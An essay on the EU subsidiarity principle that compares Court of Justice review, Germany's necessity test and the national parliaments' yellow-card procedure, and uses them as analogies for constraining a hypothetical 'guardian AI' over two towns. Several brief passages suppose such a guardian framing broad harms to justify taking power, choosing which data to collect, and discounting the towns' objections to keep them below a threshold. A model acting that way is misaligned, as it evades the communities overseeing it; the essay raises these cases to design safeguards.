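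This approach applies easily to the two towns. The upper town gets the tannery's jobs and taxes while the lower town gets the dirty water, which is a reason to doubt that the upper town will act, however skilled its engineers are. If both towns suffered equally from the pollution, that reason would disappear. A reviewer could check who gains and who loses without knowing more chemistry than the guardian, so incentives are a more practical test than comparative skill.

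In the Polish menthol case, Juliane Kokott examined the two halves of Article 5(3) separately. She criticized the directive's preamble for doing little more than repeating the treaty's words, and advised the legislators to give substantive reasons instead. She still found enough material in the Commission's supporting documents to conclude that the directive complied with subsidiarity.

Both Advocates General applied a fuller standard than the Court did and still recommended upholding the law in question. This makes it harder to attribute the Court's record entirely to its light standard. The case for Union action is very strong for roaming, and cigarettes are traded across borders. The case for the working-time directive is more doubtful. Its defenders could argue that states compete for business and might each keep working hours long for fear of losing it to the others, but the Court did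 not require the Council to show that this was happening.

### Manifest error and political choices

The light standard is called manifest-error review. Under it, a court intervenes only if the decision-maker made a plainly wrong assessment, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. The Court adopted this standard in the working-time case because the Council was making social policy choices and complex assessments. The challenger therefore has to show that no reasonable legislator could have thought the states would not cope, rather than just that they probably would have coped.

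Subsidiarity is especially hard to enforce in this way because it depends on a prediction. To decide whether the states can "sufficiently" achieve an aim, someone has to use data to estimate what fifteen or twenty-seven governments would do without a common law, and then make a political judgement about how much failure is too much. As van den Brink and colleagues point out, the treaty gives decision-makers no clear criteria for either half of the test.

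Panara cites two scholars with less flattering explanations. Antonio Estella thinks the Court sees subsidiarity as a threat to integration, and Nicholas Barber thinks enforcing it would go against the Court's ethos. One of the Court's major achievements is building a common legal order, so it may well be unenthusiastic about a principle that would shrink that order. But this motive is hard to distinguish from ordinary judicial caution, because both would lead to the same judgments. The Court has also annulled EU laws on other grounds, which somewhat weakens the idea that it always puts integration first.

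The deference also has support from people who designed the system. The convention that drafted the Constitutional Treaty, Lisbon's failed predecessor, had a working group on subsidiarity. In 2002 the group concluded that the principle was essentially political, and it wanted most of the monitoring to take place before a law entered into force. Panara thinks courts can enforce subsidiarity, and points out that Germany's constitutional court has annulled federal laws under a similar clause. But he would limit judges to exceptional cases of manifest error or abuse. He thinks that reviewing every kind of non-compliance would lead to conflicts between judges and legislators that the Union could not sustain.

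Judges who defer to the Council and the Parliament usually justify it on the grounds that the legislators know more about the subject and that voters or their governments can remove them. A guardian AI would have a much stronger claim to deference on the first ground but almost none on the second, because nobody would have elected it. Manifest-error review depends partly on the legislators' democratic position, so a designer who copied it for a guardian would lose part of its justification. The standard would also give the guardian the benefit of every doubt, and reviewers far less capable than the guardian would be in doubt most of the time.

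### Davies's objection

Gareth Davies, who called subsidiarity a "masking principle", thinks the problem arises before any judge chooses a standard of review. In *Subsidiarity: The Wrong Idea, in the Wrong Place, at the Wrong Time* (2006), he objects that anyone applying the subsidiarity test takes the Union's objective as given and never considers whether it is worth what the states would lose by giving up their own policies.

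This makes uniformity an awkward objective, as with the identical water standard that no town could achieve alone. If the legislators state their aim as "the same rule in every member state", the insufficiency condition is met by definition. The comparative condition is almost as easy to meet, since the Union can impose one rule everywhere. Nobody has to check whether the states were doing badly, and even a state with an excellent law counts as part of the problem because its law is different.

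To solve this, the judges would have to change the objective they use in the test. They could ask what harm the differences between national laws cause, and whether the states could deal with that harm while keeping their differences. Stricter review of the evidence would not be enough, because the judges are already right that the states cannot achieve uniformity on their own.

Davies would rely more on proportionality, which he thinks would let courts weigh a Union aim against the resulting loss of national autonomy. Article 5(4) does not clearly provide for that comparison. In practice, courts applying proportionality usually ask whether a measure suits its aim and whether a less restrictive measure would do, so they take the aim as given, as they do under subsidiarity. A court that weighed the value of an EU policy against the value of self-rule would also be making the kind of political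 choice that the Court of Justice says it wants to avoid. Davies is right about the defect in subsidiarity, but his remedy would demand more of judges than subsidiarity does.

The objection doesn't apply equally to every law. In *Vodafone* the Court considered what would happen if the Union regulated only wholesale prices, as well as pointing to the aim of a common price cap. Its reasoning was weakest in the working-time case, where harmonisation was both the aim and the reason for Union action. The tobacco cases are somewhere in between. Different national rules on menthol do obstruct trade, but so does nearly any difference between national product rules, at least to some degree, so the argument would justify Union action on almost any product.

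A charter could prevent the worst version by forbidding the guardian to treat uniformity as a goal in itself. The guardian would have to name a harm, such as illness in the lower town, and show that it would continue if the towns kept their different rules. But the guardian could still name a very broad harm, such as "unequal risk of illness along the river". That is nominally a harm, but removing it would require nearly uniform water rules.

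### Whether legislators restrain themselves

Defenders of subsidiarity reply that annulments are a poor measure of its effect. They argue that legislators should apply the principle while drafting a law, and that if they do so successfully, few laws that breach it will reach the Court. Similarly, the number of theft convictions doesn't show how well a law against theft deters thieves.

Van den Brink and colleagues found only a weak connection between how often states complain about subsidiarity during the legislative process and how often they challenge EU laws in court. Some states whose parliaments object frequently hardly ever go to court. The researchers attribute part of this gap to the Council, where governments can strike compromises that remove their initial concerns. Legislators may also amend a proposal until the objection no longer applies, or a government may change its mind,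 as the Dutch did when they joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office after first resisting it.

The Court sees an unrepresentative set of cases. By the time a law reaches it, the Commission has defended the law in writing and most governments in the Council have usually voted for it. If the Court annulled the law for breaching subsidiarity, it would be contradicting those governments about what their own states can do. The challenge often comes from a government that lost the vote, and that government may object more to the policy than to the Union being the one to make it.

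The history of the EU's rules on zoos shows that self-restraint can work but may not last. The Commission proposed a directive on keeping animals in zoos in 1991. After the Edinburgh summit, it replaced the proposal with a non-binding recommendation, citing subsidiarity. But the Council and the Parliament wanted binding rules, and the Council adopted a directive in 1999. No court was involved in either decision. Subsidiarity gave the Commission a reason to hold back, but the legislators could disregard it once enough of them wanted to act.

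The European Parliament itself doubts that the discipline is strong. In its November 2025 resolution, *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity*, Parliament expressed concern that there was little evidence of the Commission significantly altering its proposals after national parliaments objected. It urged the Commission not to reduce subsidiarity checks to box-ticking. It also regretted that the Commission had not properly carried out its 2018 plan to include a standard assessment grid in the documents accompanying its proposals, though it welcomed the Commission's recent efforts to improve the grid. As one of the EU's legislators, Parliament has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of a check on EU law.

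Recital H of the resolution also states that the early-warning procedure, through which national parliaments object to proposals, has led to only two cases before the Court, and that the Court found no violation of subsidiarity or proportionality in either. Parliament did not name the cases. The best candidates are the actions that Hungary and Poland brought against a 2018 directive on workers posted abroad, C-620/18 and C-626/18. That directive had drawn a yellow card from national parliaments, and the Court dismissed both actions on the same day in December 2020. However, proportionality was much more prominent in them than subsidiarity, and Parliament may instead have meant the two tobacco cases of 2016. Whichever pair it meant, those cannot be all of the Court's subsidiarity judgments, because more than two are described here.

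The reply about self-restraint depends largely on the Council, and a guardian may have no equivalent. Ministers who may one day be outvoted themselves have a reason to take a neighbour's objection seriously. A guardian that decides alone has no such reason, so all restraint would have to come from the guardian itself or from whoever reviews its decisions afterwards.

### The laws the Court did annul

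The Court has been less cautious about enforcing some other limits on EU power. In October 2000, in *Germany v Parliament and Council*, case C-376/98, it annulled a directive that banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. The legislators had relied on their power to improve the internal market. The Court held that the treaty gave them no general power to regulate that market and expressly excluded harmonising national health laws. A law based on this power had to remove real obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition.

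The judges then found that parts of the ban did neither. Newspapers cross borders, so differing national rules on press advertisements might obstruct trade. But banning tobacco posters, or advertisements on café ashtrays and parasols, did nothing to help anyone trade in those items. The Court decided the case on conferral, finding that the EU lacked the power to pass the ban, so it did not need to consider Germany's separate argument about subsidiarity.

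The Court still enforces this limit. In November 2025, in a case brought by Denmark, it annulled two provisions of a directive on minimum wages because they interfered directly in setting pay, which the treaties keep outside the Union's powers. In both cases the judges could compare the law with a text that placed something off limits, without having to predict how well the states would perform.

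Enforcing conferral can make Davies's problem worse, though. After the advertising judgment, legislators who want to use the internal-market power know that they must describe national differences as obstacles to trade. If they do this convincingly, they have also stated an objective that the states can hardly achieve alone, which nearly satisfies the subsidiarity test as well. The same could happen with a guardian whose charter covered only "cross-community harms". It would describe a cross-community harm to justify each intervention, and that description would also serve as the proof that no community could handle it.

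The Mobility Package judgment of October 2024 is more useful as a model for subsidiarity. This package of EU road-haulage laws from 2020 required lorries used for international transport to return to their company's operational centre every eight weeks. Seven states, among them Lithuania, Bulgaria and Poland, asked the Court to annul parts of the package. They objected that the return rule would force some hauliers to send lorries on long journeys merely to comply. The legislators had added this rule to the Commission's original proposal during their negotiations.

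According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* (2024), the Court annulled the rule because the Parliament and the Council had not established that they had enough information to assess whether it was proportionate. It upheld everything else, including the rules on drivers' rest and a four-day pause between series of domestic haulage jobs in a foreign state, because the legislators had not manifestly exceeded their broad discretion. The Court therefore annulled the rule even though it applied a deferential standard to the whole package.

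The judges asked what the legislators knew when they voted, and the legislators could not show that they knew enough. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether sending lorries home was a good idea. The Court had taken a similar approach in 2006, when it annulled a subsidy scheme for cotton because the calculations behind it left out some of the growers' labour costs. Both cases concerned proportionality, but the same reasoning could apply to subsidiarity. Judges could ask what information legislators had about how well the states could cope, and whether anyone had compared that with what the Union would achieve.

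After an annulment of this kind, the legislators can try again with better evidence. They have not done so here, and Agence Europe's *European Commission will not reverse annulment of provision on return of vehicles* reports that the Commission confirmed in January 2025 that it had no plans to restore the rule. A requirement to produce data can stop a measure permanently if its supporters decide the data are not worth collecting or suspect they would not help.

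This looks like the most promising part of the EU's record for a guardian AI. A human court would struggle to prove that a more capable system had misjudged the towns' water board, but it could check whether the system had measured the water, accounted for the board's recent improvements, and considered lending the board a laboratory before taking over. However, a guardian might have more data than any court could read, and might have chosen which data to collect. The towns would need to be able to submit their own measurements, and the guardian would have to respond to them.

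### The French National Assembly's case

Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, Article 8 of the subsidiarity protocol has allowed a member state to bring an action on behalf of its parliament or one of its chambers. Nobody used this route until 2024, when the French National Assembly challenged the EU's new regulation on asylum and migration management in case C-553/24. A minority of its members initiated the action, as the French constitution allows. An Advocate General has proposed dismissing the case, but the Court has not yet ruled, as far as public reports show.

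The regulation requires member states to help other states under migratory pressure, partly by taking in people who have applied for asylum there. The National Assembly asked the Court to annul the whole regulation or, failing that, the part on solidarity between states. eucrim's *Case C-553/24*, an entry in a legal database, lists sovereignty, national identity and security among the subjects of the case. Hungary supported the Assembly, while Greece, Spain and the Commission supported the Parliament and the Council.

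Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta gave her opinion on 4 June 2026, and the Court of Justice of the European Union set out her reasoning in a press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026). She accepted that the Court could hear the action, but thought that a parliament using Article 8 may complain only about subsidiarity, so claims about conferral or proportionality are inadmissible. Her reading excluded most of the Assembly's case, including its arguments that the Union lacked the power to adopt the regulation, that the solidarity mechanism would be financially harmful and that relocation would be of little use. The remaining claim was that the member states could have managed the arrival of large numbers of asylum seekers more effectively than the Union.

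If the Court agrees, a parliament could rely only on subsidiarity in an Article 8 action, and that principle has never led to an annulment. It could not argue lack of competence or disproportionality, although the Court has annulled EU laws on both grounds. A member state can still raise all three in an ordinary action for annulment, so the restriction most hurts a parliament that distrusts its own government. Communities under a guardian would be in a similar position if the charter let them sue but reserved the stronger grounds for someone else.

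On the remaining claim, Ćapeta argued more ambitiously that harmonisation should be a possible tool for achieving some distinct goal, not the goal itself. In her view, the Court should require the institutions to explain why EU action is necessary beyond a desire to harmonise, and the explanation should be "tailor made" for the law in question. This answers Davies directly, because legislators could no longer use uniformity to prove the need for uniformity. It would also make legislators consider whether EU action is necessary before they act, and give judges a specific explanation to review.

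She nevertheless found the legislators' reasons sound and the Assembly's arguments too weak to refute them. She was probably right. The legal scholar Francesco Maiani told Courthouse News that the action was "more theatrical gesture than legal action proper". He argued that, without the inadmissible claims, the Assembly was left with the idea that individual states could distribute responsibility for migrants across Europe better than the Union could. That argument would have failed even under a stricter test. The case could therefore change the law on subsidiarity without leading the Court to annul an EU law for breaching it.

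Another part of the opinion could weaken the principle. According to Courthouse News, Ćapeta compares EU action with states acting alone, and leaves out governments that cooperate outside the EU. Maiani hopes the Court will adopt this reasoning. It is practical because legislators would not have to imagine every treaty the states might have signed with each other. But Article 5(3) leaves open whether cooperation between communities counts, and this reasoning would mean that it does not. The federation could then find both towns insufficient even while their joint water board was keeping the water clean.

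## Has any court enforced a test of this kind?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has enforced such a test. Since 2004 it has struck down at least three federal measures because the federation could not show that the country needed a national rule. The test, set out in Article 72(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, applies in certain fields where both the federation and the Länder may legislate.

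Under the clause, as under Article 5(3), the higher legislature decides for itself whether it needs to use a power it already has. The clause doesn't use the word subsidiarity, though. Bröhmer (2014), in *Subsidiarity and the German Constitution*, notes that the Basic Law names the principle only in connection with Germany's part in the EU, although other provisions contain elements of it.

### The clause before and after 1994

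Rau's *Subsidiarity and Judicial Review in German Federalism* traces the clause largely to the Allied powers, who intervened while West German politicians were drafting the Basic Law. The original clause let the federation legislate in a shared field on any of three grounds: individual Länder could not regulate the matter effectively, one Land's law might harm the others, or legal and economic unity required a federal law. The first ground is very close to the EU's insufficiency condition.

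For 45 years the Court struck down no federal law under the old wording of this clause, a record similar to the EU's today. Most German constitutional scholars thought that the need for a federal law was a political question. The Court broadly agreed and reserved only the right to step in if legislators abused their discretion.

By the 1970s some critics had given up on the judges and were calling for a constitutional amendment, which came in 1994. It lets the federation legislate only if and to the extent that a federal law is necessary for equivalent living conditions, or for legal or economic unity in the national interest. The Bundesrat, or the government or parliament of any Land, can now ask the Court whether a federal law meets the clause. Some commentators still thought the terms too vague for a court to apply.

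### The geriatric-nursing judgment

The Court first ruled on the new wording in October 2002. Two years earlier, the Bundestag, the federal parliament, had passed a law to standardise the training of geriatric nurses, because each Land had its own, enormously different rules and the country was short of qualified staff. Bavaria obtained an injunction that kept the law from taking effect, and argued that differences between Land laws were legitimate and gave the federation no reason to act.

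The judges decided they could review necessity in full. They relied mainly on the intentions of those who had amended the clause, and added that the new procedure would be pointless if legislators could settle the question themselves. Rau agrees with the result but thinks the second argument was better.

The Court then narrowed each of the three permitted aims. Living conditions justify a federal law only if they have drifted so far apart that they damage the social fabric of the federal state, or if there are concrete signs that they will. Legal unity justifies one only if differences between the Länder's laws would have consequences that neither the federation nor the Länder can accept. Economic unity justifies one only if such differences, or inaction by the Länder, cause considerable disadvantages to the economy as a whole. A wish for the same rule everywhere or a general wish to improve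 people's lives isn't enough.

When assessing evidence, the judges distinguished facts from forecasts. They do not have to accept the legislators' account of the facts. They allow some latitude for forecasts but check how the legislators made them, including whether they established the facts carefully and used a suitable method. However, a law survives a factual mistake if any other consideration can justify it.

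The judges also addressed the question about cooperation that Article 5(3) leaves open. The federation may not act if the Länder's own laws are enough to protect the national interest, but the mere possibility that all the Länder will pass identical laws does not count. By that reasoning, two towns could not stop a federation from acting by saying they might one day set up a joint water board, though they would have a much better argument if a joint board already kept the river clean.

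Bavaria mostly lost. The Court rejected the federal government's claim that the law was necessary for equivalent living conditions but upheld the law on the ground of economic unity. It struck down only the provisions on nursing assistants, on the conferral ground that the federation had no power over that occupation. Rau admits to "a bit of a bitter taste" that such a strict standard ended in approval. He also doubts that the Court made the clause much clearer, because it replaced vague terms such as "equal living conditions" with other vague terms such as "legal fragmentation with problematic consequences". He leaves open how seriously the judges would take their own test.

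### Dogs, professors and tuition fees

The Court applied the test against the federation in March 2004, in case 1 BvR 1778/01. A federal law had made it a crime to breed or trade in dangerous dogs in breach of a Land's ban. The Land bans differed considerably, and the national penalty left those differences in place, so the federation could not claim that the penalty was necessary for legal unity. The Court struck the penalty down.

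The ruling on junior professors followed in July, in case 2 BvF 2/02. A 2002 amendment to the federal law on universities would have made the junior professorship the normal route to a chair, replacing the habilitation, a second major thesis after the doctorate. Adamski reports that Bavaria, Saxony and Thuringia challenged the amendment and that five of the eight judges found that the federation had exceeded its powers. At the time, the federation could pass only framework laws on higher education. These had to satisfy Article 72(2) and also leave the Länder substantial choices. According to a Bundestag paper, the Court ruled as it did because the amendment exceeded this framework power, and the ruling did not concern the junior professorship itself. The federation had failed to justify how much it was deciding for the Länder, so the case is better evidence that the Court enforces conferral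 than that it enforces subsidiarity.

Economists at DIW Berlin regretted the outcome in *Juniorprofessur stärkt Forschungsstandort Deutschland* (2004). They argued that introducing the post nationally would benefit the economy, because researchers who work independently when young are more productive. They may well be right, and this sort of argument fits the EU's comparative condition, but the German clause requires necessity, which an advantage alone doesn't establish.

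Necessity was much more central to the tuition-fee ruling of January 2005, case 2 BvF 1/03. Six Länder challenged a federal law that guaranteed free tuition for a first degree and required every Land to have official student bodies. The federal side feared that fees would deter poorer students and send others to the Länder that charged nothing. The Court was not persuaded, because the fees under discussion, about €500 a semester, were small beside a student's living costs, and the available evidence suggested that students preferred universities near home. It also expected the Länder to look after poorer students themselves. It voided both provisions.

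Seven Länder later charged general fees, and all seven had dropped them by the end of 2014. The federation had treated fees as a problem that only a national law could prevent, but each Land that tried them was able to reverse the decision.

### The childcare allowance

The Federal Constitutional Court applied the test most fully to a payment, worth €150 a month by 2015, for parents who did not use publicly funded day care for a child between about one and three years old. Before the payment became law, a Bundestag (2012) research paper had assessed the plan against the Court's standard, so legislators knew what they would have to show. Hamburg challenged the law, and the judges unanimously struck down the allowance. *No federal legislative competence for child care allowance* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2015) explains their reasons, taking the federal arguments one by one.

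The first was that parents across the country should receive the same support. Only Bavaria, Saxony and Thuringia paid a similar benefit, but the Court did not think this left parents elsewhere significantly worse off. The federal payment would not have equalised support anyway, because parents in those three states could have drawn both benefits.

The federation also pointed to differences between the Länder in the supply of day care. But it paid the allowance even where places were available, and every child already had an enforceable right to a place. Giving parents more choice was a legitimate political aim, but it did not make a federal law necessary. On economic unity, the judges thought €150 a month could hardly affect whether a parent went out to work.

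The federal government argued before the Federal Constitutional Court (2015) that parents who kept small children at home met with social disapproval in some parts of the country, and that official recognition would soften it. The judges answered that nobody had shown the disapproval to be so much worse in some Länder that it put parents there at a relevant disadvantage, and that they found such a difference hard to imagine.

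The last argument was that the allowance and a 2008 law expanding day care formed a single plan, so the allowance could share that law's justification. EU legislators have won several cases by describing two aims as interdependent. The German judges required each benefit to pass the test by itself unless the two were objectively inseparable, and they found that the 2008 law would work just as well without the allowance. They reasoned that if legislators could create a power by linking one measure to another, they would control the conditions meant to limit them. A federation that already manages floods on the towns' river and wants control of the tannery too could likewise be asked whether its flood defences would work less well without that control.

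The Court was strict in other respects, but it did not require the justification to appear in the documents behind the bill. It would have accepted good reasons that emerged only during the proceedings, but none emerged.

The federation lost these cases because the dog law could not unify anything and the allowance could not equalise anything. Judges could see this by comparing each measure with its stated purpose, without making a close call about an uncertain future or knowing more than the legislators about the subject. They have been more lenient where the measure fitted its purpose better. In its 2015 judgment, the Court repeated that a federal law need not be indispensable to legal or economic unity. It is enough that legislators may expect appreciable problems without it, and on that basis the Court had accepted the need for a federal inheritance-tax law in December 2014.

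Bavaria had defended the federal allowance. In a statement from the Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Seehofer zum Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Betreuungsgeld* (2015), its premier, Horst Seehofer, regretted the ruling but said that the power now lay with the Länder and that the aim remained. Bavaria introduced its own allowance the following year.

### The reform of 2006

By 2015 the test covered far less than it had in 2002. Federal politicians disliked the uncertainty the Court's rulings had created, and in 2006 they negotiated a large constitutional reform with the Länder. The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* now lists over thirty shared subjects in Article 74(1), and Article 72(2) applies to only ten of them, including public welfare, economic law, food and road traffic. In most of the others, such as criminal law, labour law and entry to the health professions,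 the federation may legislate without showing a need. The test would no longer apply to the law on geriatric nurses for which the Court developed it, or to the penalty for breeding dangerous dogs.

In return, the reform abolished framework laws and left university staffing and tuition fees to the Länder. It also let them depart from federal law in six fields, with the more recent law prevailing in each Land. Water management is one of the six, but the Länder may not depart from federal rules about substances and installations. A Land could therefore write its own rules on how much water a tannery may take from a river, but not on what the tannery may discharge into it, although the discharge does the most harm to a town downstream.

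Another provision covers federal laws that are no longer justified. If the Bundestag rejects a bill to return the matter to the Länder, or fails to decide on it within a year, the Länder can ask the Court to declare that the need for a federal law has ended. If the Court does so, they may replace the federal law. The EU's Amsterdam protocol stated that Community action should stop when it was no longer justified, but provided no way to obtain such a ruling.

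Rau had wondered in his comment on the 2002 judgment whether a short, clear list of subjects reserved to the federation would serve subsidiarity better than a test of necessity. The reform moved partly in that direction, although the federal list is not short. The Länder gained some guaranteed powers in return for giving up an argument they might win in court.

### Italy, where subsidiarity moved powers upward

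A constitutional reform of 2001 gave Italy's regions all legislative powers not listed for the state. It also gave administrative tasks to the municipalities, in accordance with subsidiarity, unless a higher level was needed to carry them out uniformly. The government then passed a law to speed up major infrastructure projects, and several regions objected that public works were not on the state's list.

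In judgment 303 of 2003, the Italian Constitutional Court accepted the core of the scheme. It reasoned that subsidiarity can move an administrative task to the state when lower levels cannot perform it adequately. Because public bodies may act only under a law, and one region cannot legislate for a task that spans the country, the power to legislate had to move with the task. A finding that lower levels were inadequate could therefore override the list of regional powers. The European Council had ruled out such an override for the EU at Edinburgh in 1992.

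The Italian judges set conditions: the state's assessment of the public interest must be proportionate and withstand strict review, and the state must reach an agreement with the region concerned. They have enforced the last condition, for example in judgment 383 of 2005, when they struck down parts of an energy law that did not provide for such an agreement. Even so, a guardian's charter that relied on a short list of powers would need to state that a community's failure never adds a power to the list.

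### What differed from the EU

The wording explains part of the contrast. Article 5(3) tests whether the member states can achieve "the objectives of the proposed action", which EU legislators choose. Germany's constitution names the aims, so the federation cannot make its law necessary by choosing a goal that only that law could meet. Legal unity, one of those aims, could have created the same loophole, since only a federal law guarantees uniform rules, but the judges closed it by requiring that differences between state laws have harmful consequences. The wording was probably not decisive, though, because the old German clause also contained a demanding condition and had no effect.

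The two courts differ more in the standard of proof they apply. The Court of Justice asks whether legislators were entitled to their view. The German judges examine the facts for themselves and expect forecasts to have a proper basis, although they too leave some room for political judgement.

The German court also had clearer instructions. The politicians who amended the Basic Law in 1994 created a procedure for this one question because they wanted the judges to answer it, while the EU convention's working group called subsidiarity essentially political. How the judges are appointed doesn't explain the difference. The Bundesrat elects only half of the German court's members, while the governments of the member states appoint every judge of the Court of Justice by common accord, so if choosing the judges were enough to protect the lower level, the EU's court should be the stricter one.

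Finally, two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the Bundesrat can amend the Basic Law, whereas every member state must agree to and ratify a change to Article 5(3). German judges may find it easier to be strict because politicians can correct them by amendment, as they did in 2006. The easier amendment process also let the federation negotiate the removal of most of the test within four years of the first judgment. The Länder could demand concessions in return because the amendment needed their votes in the Bundesrat, and communities under a guardian would need a similar veto over changes to its charter.

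## What has the national parliaments' early-warning procedure achieved?

The EU's national parliaments can object to a law while it is still a proposal, whereas the Länder can challenge a federal law once it exists. If enough parliaments object, the Commission has to reconsider the proposal, but it can still decide to keep it. This happened three times between the procedure's start in 2009 and the end of 2025. The Commission withdrew one proposal and kept the other two, one of which changed a great deal before it became law. The most recent case was in 2016, and parliaments now object far less often than they did at first.

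### From transmission to card

Under Protocol No 2, the Commission sends each draft law to the national parliaments at the same time as to the European Parliament and the Council. Any parliament, or either chamber of a two-chamber parliament, then has eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion, a formal statement of why it thinks the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament decides whether to consult regional parliaments first. Drafts in areas of exclusive EU competence are exempt.

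The eight weeks begin only when every language version of a proposal has been sent out. One proposal is dated 16 July 2025, but the letter that opened the procedure, the European Commission's *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2) to the Treaty on European Union* (2025), is dated 4 September, seven weeks later. The Commission also does not count August or the Christmas period. Chambers that follow its announcements therefore often have more than eight weeks to prepare.

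Each national parliament has two votes. In a two-chamber parliament, each chamber has one, so the French Senate can object even if the National Assembly does not. Sweden's single-chamber Riksdag always casts two. The 27 national parliaments have 54 votes in total, which gives the following thresholds. The lowest is a voluntary commitment in the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), and the protocol sets the others.

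| Votes out of 54 | Which proposals | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Any | Send the parliaments a joint reply covering all their concerns |
| 14 (one quarter) | Police and criminal justice | Review the proposal (yellow card) |
| 18 (one third) | All others | Review the proposal (yellow card) |
| 28 (a majority) | Laws that the European Parliament and the Council adopt jointly under the ordinary procedure | Review the proposal and, if it keeps it, justify this to both institutions (orange card) |

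After a yellow card, the Commission may keep, amend or withdraw the proposal, and must explain its choice. National parliaments have never reached the threshold for an orange card, which would also oblige the European Parliament and the Council to consider subsidiarity before finishing their first reading. Either could then stop the proposal, the European Parliament by a majority of votes cast and the Council by 55% of its members (15 governments). This adds little to the Council's existing powers, since 13 governments can already block a law by voting against it.

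The procedure counts how many parliaments object, regardless of how strong their reasons are. If a guardian AI watched over 27 towns under the same rules, the two towns on the river would have four votes between them. To defend their water board, they would need support from seven other towns that get nothing from it, because objections must reach a third of all votes. Such a procedure can stop a guardian that annoys a third of its communities at once, but it poorly protects one or two communities with a local problem.

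### The right to strike, 2012

In December 2007 the Court of Justice decided two cases, *Viking* and *Laval*, about unions that had taken industrial action against companies using cheaper labour from other member states. It recognised a right to strike, but held that a strike restricting a company's freedom to operate across borders was unlawful unless it was justified and proportionate. The rulings alarmed unions, and in March 2012 the Commission responded with a proposed regulation known as Monti II, after the former commissioner Mario Monti. It stated that neither the right to strike nor the economic freedoms took priority, and it required governments to warn each other about strikes that could seriously disrupt the internal market.

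Twelve parliaments and chambers objected, casting 19 of the 54 votes, one more than they needed. The Danish parliament, the Folketing, did much to rally the others. Several objectors pointed out that the treaties exclude the right to strike from the EU's powers over social policy. The Commission had relied instead on a treaty article that lets the EU pursue its aims without a specific power, provided every government agrees. Some parliaments thought the regulation would add nothing to the Court's judgments, while others feared it would weaken the right to strike in their own countries. The objectors also complained that the Commission had barely explained why the EU needed to act.

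In September 2012 the Commission told the parliaments that it saw no breach of subsidiarity. It withdrew the proposal anyway, saying that it was unlikely to win enough support in the European Parliament and the Council. The yellow card may have contributed, but it is hard to tell how much, because European trade unions also opposed the text and a single government could have vetoed it.

### Were the objections about subsidiarity?

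Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat thought that most of the twelve opinions were not about subsidiarity. In a 2013 article, "Yellow Card, but No Foul", the two legal scholars argued that parliaments may use the procedure only to say whether the Union or the member states should act. Many of the opinions dealt instead with whether the Union had the power to act, whether the proposed regulation was proportionate, or whether it was good policy. Fabbrini and Granat thought the proposal complied with subsidiarity because the conflict between strikes and free movement arose from EU law and no member state could settle it alone.

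Another legal scholar, Marco Goldoni, replied in 2014 that parliaments are political bodies and the procedure should be political too. A yellow card can't annul anything, so he saw little reason to hold parliaments to the standards of a court. He read the procedure as also letting them question a proposal's legal basis and content, and he valued it because it makes the Commission argue with them.

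The wording favours Fabbrini and Granat, since under the protocol parliaments must give reasons why a draft does not comply with subsidiarity. A November 2024 judgment of the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, also supports them in part. According to the European Commission's summary of the case, which was brought by the pipeline company Nord Stream 2, the court held that the protocol gives national parliaments a role only on subsidiarity, not proportionality. The company has appealed.

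The Commission's practice is closer to Goldoni's view. It counted all twelve opinions in 2012 and has remained lenient since. In 2024, three parliaments sent reasoned opinions against a proposal for common rules on calculating the taxable income of large companies. All three argued that the EU had no competence in direct taxation. That is an objection about conferral rather than subsidiarity, but the Commission still counted their six votes.

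Fabbrini and Granat are probably right about what the protocol means, but their reading requires someone to decide which objections are valid. In the EU that would be the Commission, which wrote the proposal being challenged. A guardian AI in the same position could find a flaw in nearly any objection the towns wrote, and so keep the count below the threshold without saying anything false. Its charter should therefore require that every objection sent in time be counted, and leave arguments about relevance to the review that follows.

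### The European Public Prosecutor, 2013

In July 2013 the Commission proposed a European Public Prosecutor's Office to investigate fraud against the EU budget and prosecute it in national courts. Croatia had just become the 28th member state, so national parliaments had 56 votes in total. A yellow card normally required a third of the votes, which was 19, but 14 were enough for this proposal because it concerned criminal justice. Fourteen chambers from 11 states objected, and their 18 votes triggered the card only because of the lower threshold.

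These objections were closer to the insufficiency condition than the 2012 objections were. Several parliaments argued that national prosecutors were already doing enough, with help from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates them, and OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. Others argued that the Commission had not shown that the existing system was failing, or had not given recent improvements time to work. Some objections concerned how centralised the office would be. The French Senate supported a European prosecutor in principle, but wanted a college of members from the different states to run the office.

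The Commission kept its proposal unchanged in November 2013. It argued that national authorities prosecuted too few of these frauds, with results that varied too much, and that no state could secure consistent enforcement across the Union. It treated the complaints about structure as matters of proportionality or policy, but promised to consider them in the negotiations. In effect, the Commission followed Goldoni's approach when it counted the votes and Fabbrini and Granat's recommendation when it replied.

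The governments changed the proposal much more than the Commission had. They gave the office a college with one prosecutor from each participating state, and let national authorities keep a larger role in these cases. They set up the office in 2017 through enhanced cooperation, which lets some member states go ahead without the rest. Twenty states took part at the start. Hungary and Ireland, whose parliaments had objected, were among those that stayed out.

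The European Parliament treats the enhanced cooperation as a result of the yellow card. That probably gives the yellow card too much credit, because the treaty already allowed enhanced cooperation if governments could not agree unanimously, and some governments had doubts of their own. The college is better evidence of the national parliaments' influence, since it resembles what the French Senate had asked for, although some governments wanted it too.

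### Posted workers, 2016

A posted worker is someone whose employer sends them to work temporarily in another member state. Under a 1996 directive, a Polish builder posted to Belgium was entitled to Belgian minimum rates of pay, but not necessarily to other pay that Belgian law guaranteed local builders, such as certain bonuses. In March 2016 the Commission proposed that all of the host country's mandatory pay rules should cover posted workers, and that most of its labour law should cover those posted for more than two years.

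Fourteen chambers from 11 states objected to the proposal, with 22 of the 56 votes, when 19 were needed. Ten of the states were in central and eastern Europe, and the other was Denmark. Many of the eastern parliaments saw lower wages as a legitimate advantage that their companies would lose. They also argued that the proposal came too soon, because a 2014 directive on enforcing the existing rules had not yet taken full effect. The Danish parliament wanted it to be clear that member states decide what counts as pay.

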